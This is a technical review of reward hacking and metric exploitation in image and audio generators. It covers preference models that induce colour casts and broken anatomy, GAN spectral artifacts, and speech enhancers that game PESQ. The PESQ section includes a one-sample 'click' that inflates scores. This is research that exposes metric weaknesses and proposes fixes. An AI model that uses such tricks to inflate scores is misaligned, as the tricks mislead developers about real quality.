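An obvious remedy is to give the discriminator the information it misses. Schwarz and colleagues fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with a second discriminator that received only the spectral curve. They then measured how accurately a classifier could tell real from generated images by their spectra, where 50% would mean guessing.

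| Training images | Classifier accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The second discriminator reduced the signature but didn't erase it, and FID worsened in all three cases. Very different images can have the same spectral curve, so matching the curve doesn't guarantee a better picture.

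The enlarging layer alone doesn't explain StyleGAN2's spectrum either. StyleGAN2 uses linear interpolation, which should leave too little power at high frequencies, yet its faces had a peak at the highest frequency. Schwarz and colleagues found that this peak was prominent when they averaged the images' power before taking the logarithm, but not when they averaged the logarithms. Such a difference can arise when a few images have extreme values. If nine images have a power of 1 and a tenth has 1,000, the base-10 logarithm of the average is 2.0, but the average logarithm is 0.3. A minority of images might therefore account for much of the peak.

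The best reading of the dispute is that the generator's layers set the default spectrum and the discriminator corrects weak frequencies poorly. StyleGAN3's spectra closely match those of its training images, although it uses the same discriminator as its predecessor. Better generator design can thus remove a spectral signature that adversarial training leaves in place. But many GANs are still identifiable. Three of the four generators that Cardenuto and colleagues distinguished by their spectral peaks were GANs, including StyleGAN2.

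### Discriminators in few-step image models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, and discriminators now have narrower roles, such as in training the models' autoencoders and in few-step distillation, which trains a student model to produce in one or a few steps what its teacher produces in many. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a growing number of distillation methods add an adversarial loss because it is highly effective.

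In many of these discriminators, only part of the network is trained. According to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), developers commonly freeze a copy of a diffusion model and train small classifiers on its features. The classifiers can't learn to detect a flaw if the frozen model discards the evidence. The same paper uses images from an eight-step teacher, not photographs, as its "real" examples, so the discriminator isn't trained to penalize flaws that the student shares with its teacher.

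Noise also affects what the discriminator can detect. If real and generated images don't overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly without giving the generator a useful direction for improvement. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes the common remedy of adding noise to both sets before the discriminator compares them.

*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) finds that results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Training only at high noise levels, which hide the structure of the image, gave an FID of 9.98, while moderately low noise gave 2.31. With very little noise, the discriminator relied on trivial artifacts or memorized real images, and the generator collapsed to a few kinds of output.

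Grids can also survive this kind of training. *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (2026) reports that adversarial distillation only partly removed periodic artifacts. Their period equals the width of the transformer's patches times the autoencoder's enlargement factor, so a patch width of 2 and a factor of 8 would produce a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. The paper adds a loss that compares the frequency content of generated and real images, much as Schwarz and colleagues added a critic for the spectrum.

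### Reward models that learn during training

The same idea can make a preference model harder to exploit. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 by policy-gradient learning while updating the reward model. The method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average score of generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the last two layers of the preference model's image encoder to score the references higher and the generated images lower.

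With PickScore as the critic, updating it during training raised the average score from 21.70 to 22.78, compared with 22.82 when it stayed frozen, so the two runs can be compared at nearly the same proxy score. Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the image quality of the run with the updated critic 70% of the time. A KL penalty, another safeguard, limited the score much more, to 21.84.

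Updating the critic didn't remove all of its bias. The evaluators preferred the new images' aesthetics to the original model's in 72.6% of comparisons, but the images still tended to lose quality, meaning coherent structure and freedom from artifacts. This may be because the update begins only when the generated images' average score exceeds the reference images'. Until then, a flaw can raise the score without triggering a correction.

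Some critics can't learn in this way. To reward legible writing in images, Mao and colleagues used text-recognition software, which follows fixed rules. They added a reward for similarity to a reference image, measured with CLIP. Text accuracy rose from 58% to 91%, the same as with text recognition alone, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the combined version 85.3% of the time. Its aesthetics were still slightly worse than the original model's.

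Their most successful critic was a small classifier rather than a preference model. They trained it to distinguish reference images from generated ones using features from DINO, a frozen image encoder that had been trained without human labels. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original model's on every criterion, choosing them 72.4% of the time for aesthetics. Text accuracy also rose from 59% to 69% and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, though neither score was used in training.

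The references came from another generator, Qwen-Image. They may explain some of the improvement, although evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO with DINO over direct fine-tuning on the references more than 70% of the time. The references also determine what the critic rewards. When the researchers used anime pictures as references, the generator adopted an anime style, so it could presumably adopt Qwen-Image's flaws too.

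*AdvDMD* (2026) applies this approach to few-step distillation. Its discriminator learns throughout training and also scores the noisy intermediate images, so each denoising step gets its own reward.

Developers can instead leave the main critic frozen and add others for known flaws. Hong and colleagues found that many image rewards failed to prevent artifacts and that combining several rewards only partly helped. They trained ArtifactReward, a small critic that penalizes artifacts, on a small curated set of images. Adding it made images more realistic in several reinforcement-learning setups.

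*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two types of check. A critic can identify some flaws from a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested. It detects gradual drift by comparing the image with the frozen original model's output for the same prompt, in both orders so that position doesn't affect the result. These checks are easier to interpret than a discriminator's score, but they cover only flaws that developers have already noticed.

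## Colour casts, stock styles and broken anatomy from preference models

Developers usually tune text-to-image models against a frozen preference model. The resulting flaws, such as a red or purple tint, a glossy stock style, or an extra arm, are often visible without enlarging the picture. Some appear mainly with one critic, while others appear with every reward researchers have compared.

### What the critics score

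Four critics appear in much of this research. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of the same CLIP network, fine-tuned on human choices between images made for the same prompt. Annotators made these choices for HPSv2, and users of an image-generation web app made them for PickScore. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that relates images to text. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that converts CLIP's image features into a rating from 1 to 10 and does not use the prompt.

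HPSv2 and PickScore give an image x and a prompt p a score proportional to f_img(x) · f_txt(p), the dot product of the network's image and text features. This single score covers the whole picture, so attractive colours can outweigh a malformed hand.

These critics often disagree with people. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of images from a new collection, HPDv3. PickScore picked the image people preferred in 65.6% of pairs, HPSv2 in 65.3%, the aesthetic predictor in 59.9% and ImageReward in 58.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Inconsistent training data may be part of the reason, since the average agreement among annotators in HPSv2's dataset was 59.9%.

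Other rewards check more objective properties of an image. An object detector such as Grounding DINO checks for the objects named in the prompt, and GenEval also checks whether they are combined as the prompt specifies. These rewards can be just as easy to satisfy in unintended ways. Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for the strawberries a detector found in a bowl of fruit, and the bowls held more strawberries as training continued.

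### From score to generator

Clark and colleagues describe DRaFT and an earlier method, ReFL, as versions of one algorithm. The two methods differ mainly in which denoising steps the critic's gradient passes through. The partly denoised image is again a mixture of the clean image x_0 and noise ε, x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε. The generator estimates that noise as ε_θ.

- **ReFL** stops at a random step among the last 20 of 50, predicts the clean image in one jump as (x_t − σ_t ε_θ)/α_t, and maximizes the score of that prediction.
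- **DRaFT-1** completes the image and maximizes its score, but sends the gradient back through the last step only.
- **DRaFT-LV** also adds fresh noise to copies of the finished image, denoises each copy in one step and sums the gradients. It learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1.

All three methods train on late steps, but the generator uses the same weights at every step, so training changes its behaviour at every step. Clark and colleagues used the trained weights for only part of the process and found that it took at least 10 to 20 steps with them to change the picture substantially.

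Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are policy-gradient methods that compare images within a group. As Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, explain, the generator makes several images for one prompt and the critic scores each one. The advantage of image i is its score relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r).

The algorithm then maximizes the average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i). Here ρ_i is the probability of image i under the updated generator divided by its probability under the earlier one, and ε is now a small constant. The group's mean is the baseline, and clipping removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one update.

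Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences. If four images score 0.28, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.30, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.289, 0.290, 0.290 and 0.291 give the same advantages. When the images in a group are about equally good, the preference model's slight bias toward a warmer tint can therefore determine the whole update.

Flow-GRPO was designed for flow-matching models, which normally turn a given starting noise into one fixed image, leaving no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little random noise at each step. It gives every step the same advantage, based on the finished image, although early steps determine the layout and late steps determine the details.

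### Which reward leaves which mark

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates each of three popular critics with a colour or exposure bias. The table lists these biases with other reported signatures.

| Reward | Reported signature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Reddish tones | Statement by Shen and colleagues, no measurement |
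| HPSv2 | Saturated, less photographic images | Sample images from Clark and colleagues and Hong and colleagues; human realism ratings |
| PickScore | Purple tones | Statement by Shen and colleagues, no measurement |
| PickScore | Excessive saturation | Sample images from Ma and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Overexposed areas | Statement by Shen and colleagues, no measurement |
| Aesthetic predictor | Bias toward oil paintings | Analysis by Ma and colleagues |
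| Aesthetic predictor | Nearly identical images | Sample images from Clark and colleagues |
| Object detector | Simple, object-centred scenes | Sample images from Hong and colleagues |
| GenEval | Missing or simplified backgrounds | Sample images in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* |

The three colour and exposure biases are the most specific signatures but have the weakest support. A researcher could easily measure them by tinting or brightening photographs in small steps and scoring every version. If HPSv2 gave its highest score to a version redder than the original, the critic would be biased toward red, whatever the generator or training method.

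There is better evidence that HPSv2 encourages strong colours. Clark and colleagues trained generators on HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, using the same 45 animal prompts for each, then compared images made from the same random seeds. The HPSv2 images were generally more colourful and less photorealistic. Only the reward differed between the generators, although the researchers judged the results by eye.

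Ma and colleagues used each critic, including PickScore, only to select images. They added some noise to the highest-scoring image in each batch and used it as the starting point for the next batch. The images selected with PickScore became excessively saturated. No gradient passed through the critic and no weights changed, so the saturation probably came from how PickScore scores images rather than from following its gradient.

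Human ratings confirm that tuning on HPSv2 can make images less realistic. Shen and colleagues used several methods to tune the image model FLUX on an updated version, HPSv2.1. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, with five people rating each one. They rated realism as excellent in 8.2% of images before tuning, 5.5% after tuning with ReFL, 5.3% with DanceGRPO and 8.3% with DRaFT-LV. All three methods raised the HPSv2.1 score, from 0.289 to between 0.296 and 0.298. The DanceGRPO images often looked too glossy and had bright highlights along edges.

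This experiment also comes close to the fair test of gradient access, which would compare methods at equal proxy scores. ReFL uses the critic's gradient and DanceGRPO doesn't, yet their scores (0.298 and 0.297) and realism were almost the same. DanceGRPO did better on aesthetics, with 8.5% of its images rated excellent against 6.6% for ReFL, but used 30 times as much computing time. Gradient access therefore seems to matter less for gloss and unrealistic colour than for fine noise, although Shen and colleagues did not measure the noise.

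Detector and GenEval rewards produce plain pictures because they score only the requested objects, not the rest of the scene. A plain background probably also makes the objects easier to detect. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that missing backgrounds can appear very early in training on GenEval.

A reward based on file compression gives a similar result with a known cause. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images that lose little in JPEG compression, the generator produced uniform backgrounds and smooth subjects. Reversing the reward filled the images with fine detail, and too much training on the reversed reward produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

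### Collapse to one picture

Training for a high average score can also destroy variety, because a generator gets the best average by always producing its highest-scoring image. When Clark and colleagues trained against the aesthetic predictor, the pictures first improved and then became very similar. The predictor ignores the prompt, so one kind of picture can score best for all 45 animals in the prompts.

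Randomly disabling as much as 95% of the critic's units (dropout) did not prevent the collapse in variety. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch, measured with LPIPS, made the images more varied but lowered their aesthetic score and could make them overly stylized.

A simpler remedy, scaling down the weights added in training, worked better against overfitting to the critic. DRaFT trains a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights, and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training, the developer can multiply the LoRA weights by a factor below 1 to move the generator back toward its original behaviour. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as a held-out critic, and found that this scaling kept PickScore higher than early stopping or a KL penalty did. But HPSv2 and PickScore come from the same CLIP network, so PickScore may not reveal biases they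 share.

### Janus-Pro trained on different rewards

Hong and colleagues compared the rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token instead of by denoising, in separate runs with four rewards:

- HPS (HPSv2)
- Grounding DINO
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

The researchers planned about 3,000 training steps. For HPS alone, they plotted only the first 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. They tracked eight scores, including the rewards.

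The model improved mainly on scores related to the reward it was trained on. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct composition and agreement with the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward and lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore and two other general scores did not rise consistently under any reward. Janus-Pro showed similar trends with seven billion parameters as with one billion.

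A fall in another score doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, because that score has biases too. For example, a plain photograph may score lower on the aesthetic predictor because it doesn't resemble an oil painting. The images themselves are more convincing evidence. Under every reward, Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. They showed examples of these flaws but did not count them.

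To find out why training left such flaws in place, they collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt, and checked which image each critic scored higher. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct answer.

| Critic | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
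| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Critics with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. HPS almost always gave the two images different scores, but its choices were no better than guessing. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 78% and 74% of cases respectively. So these two critics seldom penalize a broken object, but they don't seem to reward one either.

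MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score more often than chance would explain. They may reward a feature that accompanies the flaws, such as richer detail. The test can't identify that feature because the two images in a pair can differ in more than the flaw.

Hong and colleagues built the critic ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, with an instruction to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is p_no/(p_yes + p_no), where p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities for the two answers. The instruction began as one short question. An algorithm refined it by repeatedly examining images the model had misjudged, proposing new wordings and keeping those that best separated clean images from flawed ones. This required only about 200 labelled images. The 80% accuracy may partly reflect this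 tuning, since the other critics were built for different purposes.

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o graded the results on the WISE benchmark. The table gives its realism scores (higher is better).

| Reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
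| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. With HPS, it lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.612 to 0.547 in the smaller model. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less saturated colour. No people rated the images, so some of the gain in realism could reflect features that GPT-4o and ArtifactReward both overrate. ArtifactReward is also a frozen critic, and a model trained for longer might learn to exploit it.

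Tuning the smaller model on any of the rewards raised its realism score, so many of the anatomical flaws in its images may have been present before tuning and gone uncorrected. Tuning the larger model on HPS or Grounding DINO lowered its realism score, which is better evidence that training on those rewards caused harm. Broken anatomy is therefore weak evidence of which reward a developer used.

### Why late denoising steps matter

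ReFL and DRaFT-1 train on the late steps, which refine colour and texture after the layout is largely fixed. Shen and colleagues suspected that this encourages reward hacking. To test this, they needed a way to train on early steps, where ReFL's one-jump prediction is too inaccurate to score.

Direct-Align starts with a finished image x_0, adds noise ε to produce x_t, and stores ε. Because ε is known, (x_t − σ_t ε)/α_t recovers the image exactly. The generator estimates only a small share of the noise, and Direct-Align removes the rest using the stored values. The critic therefore receives a recognizable picture even when x_t is 95% noise, and its gradient reaches the generator through that estimated share.

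Shen and colleagues trained three versions of FLUX on PickScore, using the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared one image from each version and, if any was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, marked the worst as hacked. The version trained only on late steps received far more marks, though the version trained on all steps also received a considerable number. Because annotators could mark only one image per prompt, the test ranks the versions but may miss flaws in the better ones.

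*Explore or Converge?* gives a similar explanation, that late optimization mostly exaggerates local details. It proposes using the preference reward only in the middle stage and encouraging stable convergence afterwards.

Late denoising steps can't be the only cause. Janus-Pro has no denoising steps, but it also produced oversaturated images when trained on HPS. Training FLUX with Direct-Align, which gives less weight to late steps, still reduced the share of images with excellent realism from 8.2% to 5.9%. Changing when the generator learns from a biased critic reduces some flaws but doesn't remove the critic's bias.

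### Adding more rewards

Shen and colleagues found that mixing critics to offset their biases led to a compromise between those biases and did not remove either one. For example, CLIP's similarity score tends to produce underexposed images, and HPSv2.1 tends to produce oversaturated ones.

Suppose two critics' scores are added together, and a small increase in colour intensity raises one score by 3 and lowers the other by 1. The effects cancel only if the second critic has three times the weight, and the right ratio changes as the pictures change. If neither critic responds to an extra limb, no choice of weights will penalize it. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the images remained oversaturated and still had structural flaws.

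*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports more success from combining rewards that measure different things. A generator trained only on GenEval often placed the right objects in front of an empty background. Adding HPSv2.1 preserved the objects and restored richer scenes. This delayed reward hacking, but the same shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so the paper also recommends early stopping. These observations come from example images, and the paper does not count how often backgrounds were missing.

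In the paper, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPSv2.1 when trained on each reward separately. Training on both, together with CLIP similarity, lowered the scores to 0.924 and 0.313. Part of the benefit of combining rewards may therefore come from optimizing each one less strongly. A comparison at equal GenEval scores would show how much the second reward itself prevents empty backgrounds.

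### Subtracting a shared bias

Shen and colleagues' main remedy, SRPO, uses one critic twice. It scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with a desired phrase such as "Realistic photo" and one with an unwanted phrase such as "CG Render" (computer graphics). The reward is the difference:

r = f_img(x) · (C_1 − C_2),

where C_1 and C_2 are the text features of the two prompts. If a red tint adds 0.05 to both scores, it adds nothing to the difference. The method cancels only biases that are equally strong for both prompts. If vivid colours raise the "CG Render" score more, the generator loses reward for using them.

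After SRPO training on HPSv2.1, annotators rated the realism of 38.9% of FLUX's images as excellent, up from 8.2%. For aesthetics, the share rose from 9.8% to 40.5%. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, so a developer tracking only that score would have missed the improvement.

SRPO builds on Direct-Align, which lowered realism when used with the ordinary reward, so the opposed prompts probably account for most of the gain. Some of the gain may come from asking for realism, which the other methods did not do. To check this, Shen and colleagues added realism-related words to the original FLUX model's prompts for 200 photographs. Their tuned model, prompted without those words, still did significantly better than the original.

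SRPO works only if the critic recognises the chosen words. "Painting" is very common in HPSv2's training prompts and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is rare, and training toward that style produced grid-like artifacts, with most human ratings staying close to the original model's. The aesthetic predictor takes no text input, so Shen and colleagues compared its scores for a clean image and a slightly noisy copy, which also reduced hacking in their examples.

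### Newer preference models

A more accurate critic should have fewer errors to exploit. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a larger vision-language model and adds images from recent generators and high-quality photographs to its training data. It assigns each image a normal distribution of scores instead of a single score, so that inconsistent human choices have less influence. Its choice matched human preference on 76.9% of HPDv3's test pairs.

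Ma and colleagues changed one part at a time to explain the improvement. A CLIP model trained in the same way reached 63.5%, and the larger model trained only on HPSv2's data reached 66.6%. The improvement therefore required both the larger model and the better data. Replacing single scores with distributions added only 0.6 percentage points.

In a test with 100 pairs of images, people preferred the image chosen with HPSv3 to the one chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. The test used repeated selection of images, so it doesn't show how HPSv3 performs when a generator trains on it for thousands of steps.

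*HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3 becomes less able to tell images apart during such training. As the generated images became more alike, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The new critic, HPSv3++, also takes the current stage of training as input and adjusts its scores accordingly. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

A wider spread is weak evidence of better judgment, because the developers trained HPSv3++ partly to spread its scores. For the same images, changing the stage input from the start of training to the end increased the spread in 98.3% of groups. Flow-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the scores in a group by the same factor doesn't affect the generator. HPSv3++ can improve training only by changing the order of the images or the relative gaps between their scores.

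It does seem to rank images better, with 86.7% accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs, about ten percentage points above HPSv3. The new training data may also be harder to learn by shortcut. Each comparison uses images from the same generator, Qwen-Image, so the critic can't score well just by recognizing a stronger model's style. The annotators judged agreement with the prompt separately from visual quality, which included plausible anatomy and the absence of obvious artifacts.

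The developers then tuned Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO on each critic, using the same settings. Twelve people compared the results for 100 prompts and preferred the images from HPSv3++ training 77.5% of the time. They did not compare either set with images from the original Qwen-Image, so training on HPSv3++ could still have introduced flaws that the original model lacked.

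## Whistles, clicks and buzzing in optimized audio

Speech enhancement software removes noise from recordings. Its developers compare systems largely by automatic quality scores, and several groups have trained systems to raise those scores. Some of these systems produce recordings that score extremely well but sound worse than the untreated originals.

### How software scores speech

Listening tests often ask people to rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score (MOS). PESQ, a hand-designed formula, predicts this score by comparing a recording with a clean original. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardized it in 2001 for telecommunication systems and later replaced it with a successor, POLQA. PESQ is still the usual benchmark for speech enhancement. It works in four steps:

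1. Level alignment estimates how loud each recording is from its power and scales the two to match.
2. Time alignment shifts them so that the same sounds coincide.
3. An auditory transform divides both recordings into short windows and approximates how the ear responds to each frequency.
4. The formula measures the remaining differences, called disturbances, combines them over frequency and time, and converts the result to the MOS scale.

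The standard formula isn't differentiable, so developers who want a gradient need a substitute. A software package called torch-pesq rewrites PESQ in differentiable form and leaves out time alignment. MetricGAN instead trains a neural network, D, to imitate PESQ. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, give its loss as the average of

(D(x, x) − 1)² + (D(x, x̂) − Q)²,

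where x is the clean recording, x̂ is the enhanced one, and Q is the PESQ score of x̂, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The enhancement system minimizes (D(x, x̂) − 1)².

D is a critic trained alongside the generator, like a GAN discriminator, but it learns to reproduce PESQ scores instead of separating real recordings from generated ones. It therefore learns not to penalize whistles that don't lower the PESQ score.

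Other critics, such as DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS, score audio without comparing it to a clean original. They are neural networks trained to predict listeners' ratings. DNSMOS gives separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. *GSRM* (2026) points out that such predictors give no reasons for their scores.

### Training on PESQ alone

*The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when PESQ is the only training target. The researchers trained one version of a network to minimize squared error between the enhanced and clean waveforms, and another to maximize PESQ through torch-pesq. Both used VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech.

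| Recordings | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

SI-SDR compares the power of the part of the output that matches the clean speech with that of the rest. At −19.8 decibels, the rest has about 95 times as much power as the matching part. The word error rate comes from speech-recognition software, which still transcribed the PESQ-trained model's output about as accurately as the noisy input.

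The PESQ-trained model learned to add high-pitched artifacts, even though its PESQ of 3.82 would have suggested a state-of-the-art system. Ten audio experts rated several versions of ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the PESQ-trained model the lowest ratings, below the untreated noisy recordings. The squared-error model had the same architecture and received the best ratings of the enhancement models, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the artifacts.

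### The click

To find other weaknesses in PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version of the network to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as low as possible. This version had the second-highest PESQ of the three and an average SI-SDR of −70.6 decibels. It had learned to insert a click at the start of each recording, so loud that the speech after it was inaudible. The researchers had to cut the first half second and remove the lowest frequencies for the listening test, and the experts still rated the result below the noisy input.

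The researchers then tried adding the click without a network. Their one-parameter "enhancer" replaces the first sample of a noisy recording with a fixed number and leaves everything else unchanged. The best number varied between recordings, with a median of 666. Using 666 for every recording raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

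The trick works mainly because of level alignment, which estimates loudness from the sum of the squared samples. A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 samples. If ordinary samples lie between −1 and 1, with a typical size of 0.05, their squares add up to 120. The click alone adds 666², or about 444,000. Ignoring the frequency weighting in PESQ, the estimated power is about 3,700 times too high and the estimated amplitude about 61 times too high. Level alignment therefore turns the whole recording down far too much. The noise becomes much quieter along with the speech, so PESQ severely underestimates the disturbance.

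The click should still count as a disturbance, but PESQ misses it because of the windows in its auditory transform. PESQ multiplies each stretch of sound by a Hann window, a curve that rises smoothly from zero and falls back to zero. The click is the first sample of the first window, where the curve is zero, and later windows start after it. A large change in the signal is therefore lost before the comparison, as with the image metrics that merge different pictures.

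The ITU's guide to PESQ recommends at least half a second of silence at both ends of a recording. Adding silence before the click would move it away from the zero at the start of the first window.

De Oliveira and colleagues also repaired torch-pesq by replacing the sum of squares in its loudness estimate with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme value among 48,000 hardly changes a percentile, so the click no longer distorts the estimate. The repaired version still correlated at 0.973 with the original PESQ. But the repair addresses only this weakness, and the model that produces high-pitched artifacts exploits others.

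The researchers caution that the loss weights and the network's random starting weights affect which weaknesses training exploits. Another model trained on PESQ may therefore produce neither a click nor a high-pitched sound.

### Optimizing single recordings

In the same study, the researchers optimized six noisy recordings directly, treating every sample as an adjustable number. To rule out the click, they kept the first and last few hundred samples fixed. They then ran 25,000 steps of gradient-based optimization on each recording.

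Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while SI-SDR fell from 8.5 to 0.5 decibels and POLQA from 3.46 to 2.73. The recordings contained distortions and louder noise than the originals. Optimizing PESQ can therefore damage speech even when no network layers are involved, although the damage sounded different from the high-pitched artifacts.

For some recordings, the real PESQ score eventually fell while the torch-pesq score kept improving. The optimizer was apparently exploiting small differences between PESQ and torch-pesq, its differentiable copy. A differentiable substitute can therefore add its own weaknesses to those of the original metric.

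### PESQ as a small part of the loss

When developers train on PESQ, they usually add it to a loss that compares waveforms or spectra, which should limit the damage. De Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this practice with two speech enhancement systems.

The first, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion-based system with a torch-pesq term in its loss. The researchers compared versions with this term weighted at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. They tested each version on recordings similar to the training data (VoiceBank-DEMAND) and on a different, harder collection (EARS-WHAM).

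| Version | PESQ, similar data | SI-SDR, similar data | PESQ, different data | SI-SDR, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 8.4 dB | 1.24 | 5.4 dB |
| No PESQ term | 2.91 | 19.4 dB | 1.85 | 12.7 dB |
| Weight 0.0005 | 3.56 | 13.2 dB | 2.26 | 7.9 dB |
| Weight 0.001 | 3.73 | 7.7 dB | 2.32 | 3.2 dB |

As PESQ rose from 2.91 to 3.73, SI-SDR fell from 19.4 to 7.7 decibels, slightly below the noisy input's score. Changes that people barely hear, such as phase shifts, can also lower SI-SDR, so this result alone doesn't prove that the speech sounded worse.

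The second system, SEMamba, uses the MetricGAN approach as one of several loss terms. Adding this term raised PESQ, the score it was meant to improve, only from 3.35 to 3.42 on similar data, and lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on different data. The imitation network was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND and was less accurate elsewhere. For the noisy EARS-WHAM recordings, it predicted an average PESQ of 1.61 when the real average was 1.24.

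Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of loudness-matched recordings in a soundproof booth and chose the better one in each pair. For SB-SGMSE+, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gave strengths of 0.534 without PESQ, 0.371 with the lower PESQ weight and 0.095 with the higher weight. These strengths imply that listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the lower-weight version about 59% of the time, and over the higher-weight version about 85% of the time. The experts also preferred SEMamba without its PESQ-based term (p = 0.03).

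The preference depended on the data. On recordings similar to the training data, SB-SGMSE+ did about equally well without PESQ and with the lower PESQ weight, and the two versions of SEMamba also did about equally well. On recordings that differed from the training data, the versions without PESQ had win rates about 15 percentage points higher. A small PESQ term may therefore do little audible harm on familiar data, even when it lowers SI-SDR by six decibels, but the study gives no evidence that it makes speech sound better.

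De Oliveira and colleagues also examined three composite scores that papers often report alongside PESQ. Each score includes PESQ, which accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance. A system trained on PESQ can therefore appear to improve on four measures when it has mainly improved on PESQ.

### Tones from upsampling layers

A high-pitched sound can come from uneven convolution overlap rather than from optimization against PESQ. The same overlap that causes checkerboard patterns in images produces a steady tone in audio, because a pattern that repeats at regular intervals in time has a pitch. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) describes how listeners perceive such tones as a "high-frequency buzzing noise".

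*Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) reports tones in the output of untrained networks with transposed or sub-pixel convolution. The frequency of a layer's tone is the layer's output sampling rate divided by its upsampling factor. If a layer doubles the rate from 4,000 to 8,000 samples per second, the tone is at 4,000 Hz. Later layers add their own tones and copy the earlier ones to higher frequencies. After two more doublings, the output can contain tones at 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 Hz.

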